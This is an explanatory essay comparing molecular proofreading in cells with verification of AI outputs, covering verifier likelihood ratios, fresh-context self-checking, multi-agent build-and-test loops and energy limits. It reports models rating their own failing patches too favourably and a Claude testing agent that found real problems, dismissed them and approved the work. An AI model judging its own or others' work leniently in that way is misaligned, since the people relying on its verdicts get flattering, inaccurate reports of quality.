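Other self-copying machines would not necessarily be stable. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers space probes that build copies of themselves, an idea based on von Neumann's later work. In his example, each generation loses 5% of its function, and the probes can no longer reproduce after about 45 generations, even though their software stays intact. This result depends on the assumption that each generation inherits all the earlier losses. Kowald accepts that engineers could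 avoid the decline with stricter quality control, but argues that they would have little reason to, because checks slow copying and the builders would not live to see the distant generations.

The link to ageing is less clear. *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* (Ke, Mallik and colleagues, 2017) reports that several studies in the 1980s found no significant increase in errors with age in cultured human cells or in the livers of rats and mice. Many of these studies used ribosomes or proteins extracted from cells, so they may have missed changes that occur in a living cell. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* (2022) cites other evidence that errors may increase with age in cultured mammalian cells.

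Errors could shorten life even if they don't multiply. Ke and colleagues measured reading errors in cells from young adult rodents of species with maximum lifespans of 4 to 32 years. Cells from longer-lived species made fewer errors at the first two codon positions, even after the researchers accounted for how closely the species were related. Because the animals were all young adults, the result concerns the baseline error rate, not a rise during life.

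Zheng and colleagues looked for the same relationship within one species, using 235 strains of yeast. Accuracy and lifespan were not correlated across all the strains. A correlation appeared only when they left out shorter-lived strains, and it was strongest among the longest-lived tenth, about 24 strains. They argue that most strains die of other causes before errors matter. In a more direct test, they replaced one gene, *VPS70*, with another strain's version, which lowered the error rate by about 8% and lengthened life by about 9%. Both effects disappeared when they blocked the vacuole, the compartment where yeast breaks down waste. The gene may therefore help cells destroy faulty proteins after making them, without making the ribosomes any more accurate.

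## How far does the comparison between cells and AI hold?

The same arithmetic applies to checking a cell's molecules and an AI's answers, but their errors have different causes, so only some of the cell's methods work for AI.

Published comparisons between AI error correction and biology are mostly general. Meyerson and colleagues point to genetic recombination and to elephants' unusual resistance to cancer as signs that large systems need error correction to last. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, describes a pattern common to biology, engineering and science, in which variation produces candidates and an outside test selects among them. The five closer matches in this table are inferred from research in each field, and neither source makes them.

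| In a cell | In an AI system | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination factor, d | Likelihood ratio, β/α | d depends on the molecules and the enzyme, but β/α also depends on who made the errors and how strict the verifier is |
| Driven step between two tests | Fresh context for the second check | The molecule meets new thermal noise, but the model keeps the same weights |
| Discarded molecules | Rejected answers | The right molecule is always available for another try, but the right answer may not be |
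| Template | Test, formal statement or written criteria | Many tasks have no written standard |
| Fuel | Electricity | Fuel limits accuracy directly, but electricity does not |

### Multiplying the odds

Passing a test multiplies the odds that a molecule or an answer is right, by up to d in a cell and by β/α in an AI system. Slowing the reaction that follows a molecular test is like making a verifier stricter, because either change makes the system reject more right candidates as well as more wrong ones.

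A given enzyme has the same d for every valine molecule, but a model's wrong answers differ from one another. Approval by Qwen2.5-72B had a likelihood ratio of up to 3.1 for answers from a weak generator and at most 1.2 for answers from a strong one. Han therefore argues that developers should measure a verifier on the errors of the generator it will check, not on planted errors or those of another model.

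Earlier text in the conversation can also change the ratio. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open models look for errors in worked mathematics solutions. In some of these checks, the conversation already contained a completed check and repair of a different solution. The models then flagged correct solutions as wrong less often, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, than after an unrelated exchange of similar length. The researchers detected no improvement in the models' ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

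For example, Ministral-3-14B accepted 31% of right solutions and 3.1% of wrong ones with no earlier exchange. After checking and repairing another solution, it accepted 37% of right solutions and 4.3% of wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio fell from about 10 to 8.7, although it made fewer mistakes overall on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The effect may not apply to every model. The researchers had excluded two models that hardly responded to changes in the instructions, and one of these flagged more correct solutions after the exchange.

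### Brilliant's case for a fresh context

A model that checks an answer in a fresh context doesn't see the reasoning that produced it, and this separates the two tests, as the driven step does in cells. But the model's second reading uses the same weights, whereas a molecule meets new random motion in its second test. Choosing words partly at random may add some noise to the second reading, but that only helps with errors the model sometimes catches. According to *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a misunderstanding of the question usually recurs when the model tries again.

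Brilliant argues for using fresh contexts even when the generator and verifier are the same model. In one proposed arrangement, the model solves a problem in one context. In a second context, it is given only the answer and produces the strongest arguments for and against it. In a third, it decides which argument is better.

The mathematical part of the preprint describes why ordinary self-checking might fail. Let Z be a weakness that the generator and verifier share, such as a type of calculation that both get wrong. Suppose that, for someone who already knows the answer and Z, the verifier's score adds nothing about whether the answer is right. Then:

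information from the score ≤ information from Z

Both sides measure information about whether the answer is right, beyond what the answer itself reveals. The same limit applies to any number of checks that meet the assumption.

This result doesn't show that self-checking is weak, because Z could carry a lot of information. Brilliant acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that anyone could define Z broadly enough to make the inequality true of any system. The result also doesn't show that a fresh context helps.

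Brilliant's claims about fresh contexts became more cautious during 2026. The February version said that the method reduced shared errors "without requiring additional computational cost". The May version calls the method an engineering heuristic, acknowledges that a fresh context with the same weights has the same blind spots, and leaves controlled experiments to future work. It also limits the claim about computation to comparisons with very long reasoning in a single context.

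Several noisy verdicts can come closer to a shared limit than one can, so the limit does not support the February version's further claim that several approvals together give no more information than one. In Han's example of shared errors, a second check still reduced the failure rate from 23.1% to 13.3%.

### Experiments with fresh contexts

The best evidence for a fresh context comes from Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*. They had models write patches, or fixes for software bugs, and rate how likely the patches were to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. GPT-5 rated its patches in three settings:

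- **In a fresh context**, with the patch in the user's message, GPT-5 would rate a working patch above a failing one in 99% of pairs.
- **In a follow-up question** in the same conversation, it would do so in 92% of pairs.
- **In the same reply** that contained the patch, it would do so in 89% of pairs.

The number of wrongly ordered pairs was therefore 8 to 11 times as high without a fresh context. Most of the increase came from GPT-5 rating its failing patches higher.

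The fresh context also moved the patch from the model's reply to the user's message, as in Tsui's experiments on the blind spot. Position alone does not explain the result, because Claude Sonnet 4 ordered 99% of pairs correctly when rating GPT-5's patches, even when the patch appeared as its own earlier reply. Telling a model that it had written a patch also made little difference. The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch and the patch appeared as its own earlier reply.

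GPT-5's 99% result in a fresh context also shows that two instances with the same weights do not always miss the same errors. But the task may have been unusually favourable, since other experiments found that models often accept their own wrong answers even in a fresh context.

Song's experiment with planted errors suggests that repeated fresh reviews can find different errors. One fresh review by Claude Opus 4.6 found 27% of the errors on average, and two together found 42.7%. If the reviews had been independent and all the errors equally hard to find, two would have found about 47%. This comparison is rough because the results varied considerably between runs. Planted errors do not come from the model's own weaknesses, so its reviews may overlap more on real errors.

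Pairing one Claude review with one by a different model raised the total to 56.7%. This was not significantly higher than the total from two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was different.

A second review scored higher in a fresh session than in the original one (28.6% against 21.7%), on a measure that combines detection and false alarms. But Song notes that the model reviewed in Korean in the original session and in English in the fresh one, so language may account for some of the difference.

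A fresh context can also remove misleading material. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026), a contaminated conversation affected 14 of 20 answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. When the model checked its answers in a separate, clean call, 3 of 20 remained affected. That was the best result among the models tested, whose median reduction was 36.5%. When models were asked to reflect within the contaminated conversation, the results ranged from a 45% reduction to a 14% increase.

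Even harmless text may make a model check its work less. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model continued almost complete reasoning with or without a long additional input. With the extra input, it stopped reasoning in 46% of cases, compared with 21% without it, and used fewer words such as "wait".

A system that starts again can still keep some of its earlier work. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models on easy questions over 100 turns. After turn 20, the models answered 10% to 14% of questions correctly with the full conversation and 82% to 86% with a verified summary of it. The experiment measured answering rather than checking, but a verifier might benefit from a similar summary. Any mistake in the summary would carry over into the new context.

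A model checking its own output can also benefit from new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several advantages a verifier can have, including comparing several attempts to see where they disagree, answering a narrower question and running a targeted search for a source. These give the verifier something the generator did not use, whereas a fresh context alone only removes information.

### Paying for rejected work

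Cells and AI systems both pay for what they discard, and both need more attempts per accepted candidate as fewer candidates pass.

The comparison is less accurate when the system tries again after rejecting a candidate. A ribosome that discards a transfer RNA will eventually encounter the right one, because the cell contains a supply of it. A generator may never produce the right answer to a problem, so an AI system needs a rule for when to stop.

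However, an AI system can use information from a rejected answer to improve its next attempt, which an enzyme that discards a molecule cannot do. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system in which one Claude agent built software and another tested it. The testing agent clicked through the running program and reported specific faults, which the building agent then tried to fix.

The engineer compared this system with a single agent on one task, building a program for making video games. The full system cost over 20 times as much, but its game worked, while the single agent's game did not respond to the player. Checking accounted for only part of the extra cost, because a third agent had expanded the request into a much larger project.

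Checking became less valuable when the engineer switched to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The testing agent still helped with work at the edge of the model's abilities, but it added unnecessary cost on tasks the model could do reliably alone.

### Working without a template

The template is beside the new strand at every step of DNA copying. A few AI tasks also supply a standard to check against, such as the clauses of a logic puzzle or the formal statement of a theorem. With such a standard, it may matter less whether the model checking an answer also wrote it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested four mid-tier models on instructions that a program could check. The models accepted verified corrections to their own drafts about 80% to 85% of the time, roughly as often as models that had not written the drafts. The study did not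 test judgements of style or factual accuracy.

When a standard is missing, people can sometimes write one. The Anthropic engineer found that asking whether a web page was beautiful gave inconsistent answers, so Claude scored it on design quality, originality, craft and functionality. For software, the two agents agreed on a list of testable requirements before each stage of work, including 27 for one stage.

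Such a list is less independent than a template, which exists before the copy. If both agents misunderstand the user's request, the list will contain the misunderstanding and the finished work will pass. Claude was also not a strict judge, even with written criteria. In early runs, it found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to compare its verdicts with human judgement and revise its instructions several times, so part of the standard came from a person.

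*Detection Is Not Enough* tries to derive a standard from the model's own reasoning. The method turns the model's worked solution into a small program, changes one number in the question and runs the program to predict the new answer. If the model then gives a different answer to the changed question, its original reasoning may have been faulty, but a model that misreads both questions in the same way will pass. None of the uses the researchers tried improved accuracy significantly. Mismatch repair has a similar limitation when the old strand is unmarked, because it can detect a mismatch but can't identify which strand is wrong.

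### Fuel and Landauer's bound

For molecular copying, physics sets a direct relationship between energy and accuracy. *Thermodynamics of Error Correction* (2015) gives a lower limit for strongly driven proofreading:

error rate ≥ equilibrium error rate × e^(−S)

Here S is the entropy that the process produces for each wrong unit it adds, and it measures dissipated energy. Lowering the limit tenfold requires S to rise by 2.3, which corresponds to about 5.7 kJ/mol at 25 °C.

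Computing has a physical minimum too. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

minimum heat per bit = k_B × T × ln 2

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts it at 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) cites an experiment that came close to this limit with a microscopic particle held by laser light.

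This limit matters little for an AI check today, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and generates a 1,000-token check. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) counts two operations per parameter per token and 16 erased bits per operation.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Operations: 2 × 100 billion × 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
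| Landauer's minimum: operations × 16 × 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.000009 joules |
| Energy on a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second at 700 watts | 140 joules |

The chip's figures roughly match the rated performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. The chip would use about 15 million times Landauer's minimum, even without counting cooling or time spent waiting for data. Newer chips are more efficient, but not by nearly that factor. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 140 joules of electricity costs about 0.0004 cents, so the thermodynamic minimum has no practical effect on the price of a check.

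*Photons = Tokens* assumes 12 erased bits per token instead of 16 per operation, which lowers the minimum further, by a factor of more than 200 billion.

The energy cells use is much closer to these limits. The ATP reaction that charges transfer RNA supplies about 57 kJ/mol, about 33 times Landauer's minimum for one bit. The two limits describe different processes, so this compares amounts of energy rather than efficiency. No similar formula links an AI system's error rate to its energy use. More electricity can power more checks, but a verifier that makes the same mistake as the generator may still accept it every time.

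### Does the analogy add anything?

A sceptic could say that the analogy only restates statistics. Bayes' rule explains how a test multiplies the odds, and probability theory explains why repeated tests need independent errors. Han's theory of repeated AI checks builds on von Neumann's work on unreliable components and does not need the comparison with enzymes. Information theory can also describe proofreading in cells. *Information-to-energy trade-offs and the optimal alphabet of polymer replication* (2026) proposes comparing proofreading with Claude Shannon's limit on sending information through a noisy channel.

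The objection is correct about the mathematics, but knowing from probability theory that the errors should be separate isn't enough to build a system in which they are. Cells provide working designs, such as a driven step between two tests, a second site that tests a different property, and a mark that identifies the original. Researchers have also measured how much fuel and time some of these designs use and how much material they discard. That is the best reason to study them, although a design that works for molecules is only a hypothesis for AI.

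Some of these hypotheses will be wrong. In the simple model of proofreading, several mild tests discard fewer correct molecules than one severe test of equal accuracy, because the thermal noise is new in each test. But in Han's example of shared errors, the fifth check catches only 26% of the errors that reach it, so a different kind of check could be a better use of the money.

In *E. coli*, multiplying the separately measured effects of the exonuclease and mismatch repair greatly overstates their combined benefit, mainly because disabling the exonuclease overloads mismatch repair. AI developers who measure each check separately and multiply the results could make a similar mistake, though more likely because their checks miss the same errors. They can avoid it by testing each later check on the errors that the earlier ones let through.
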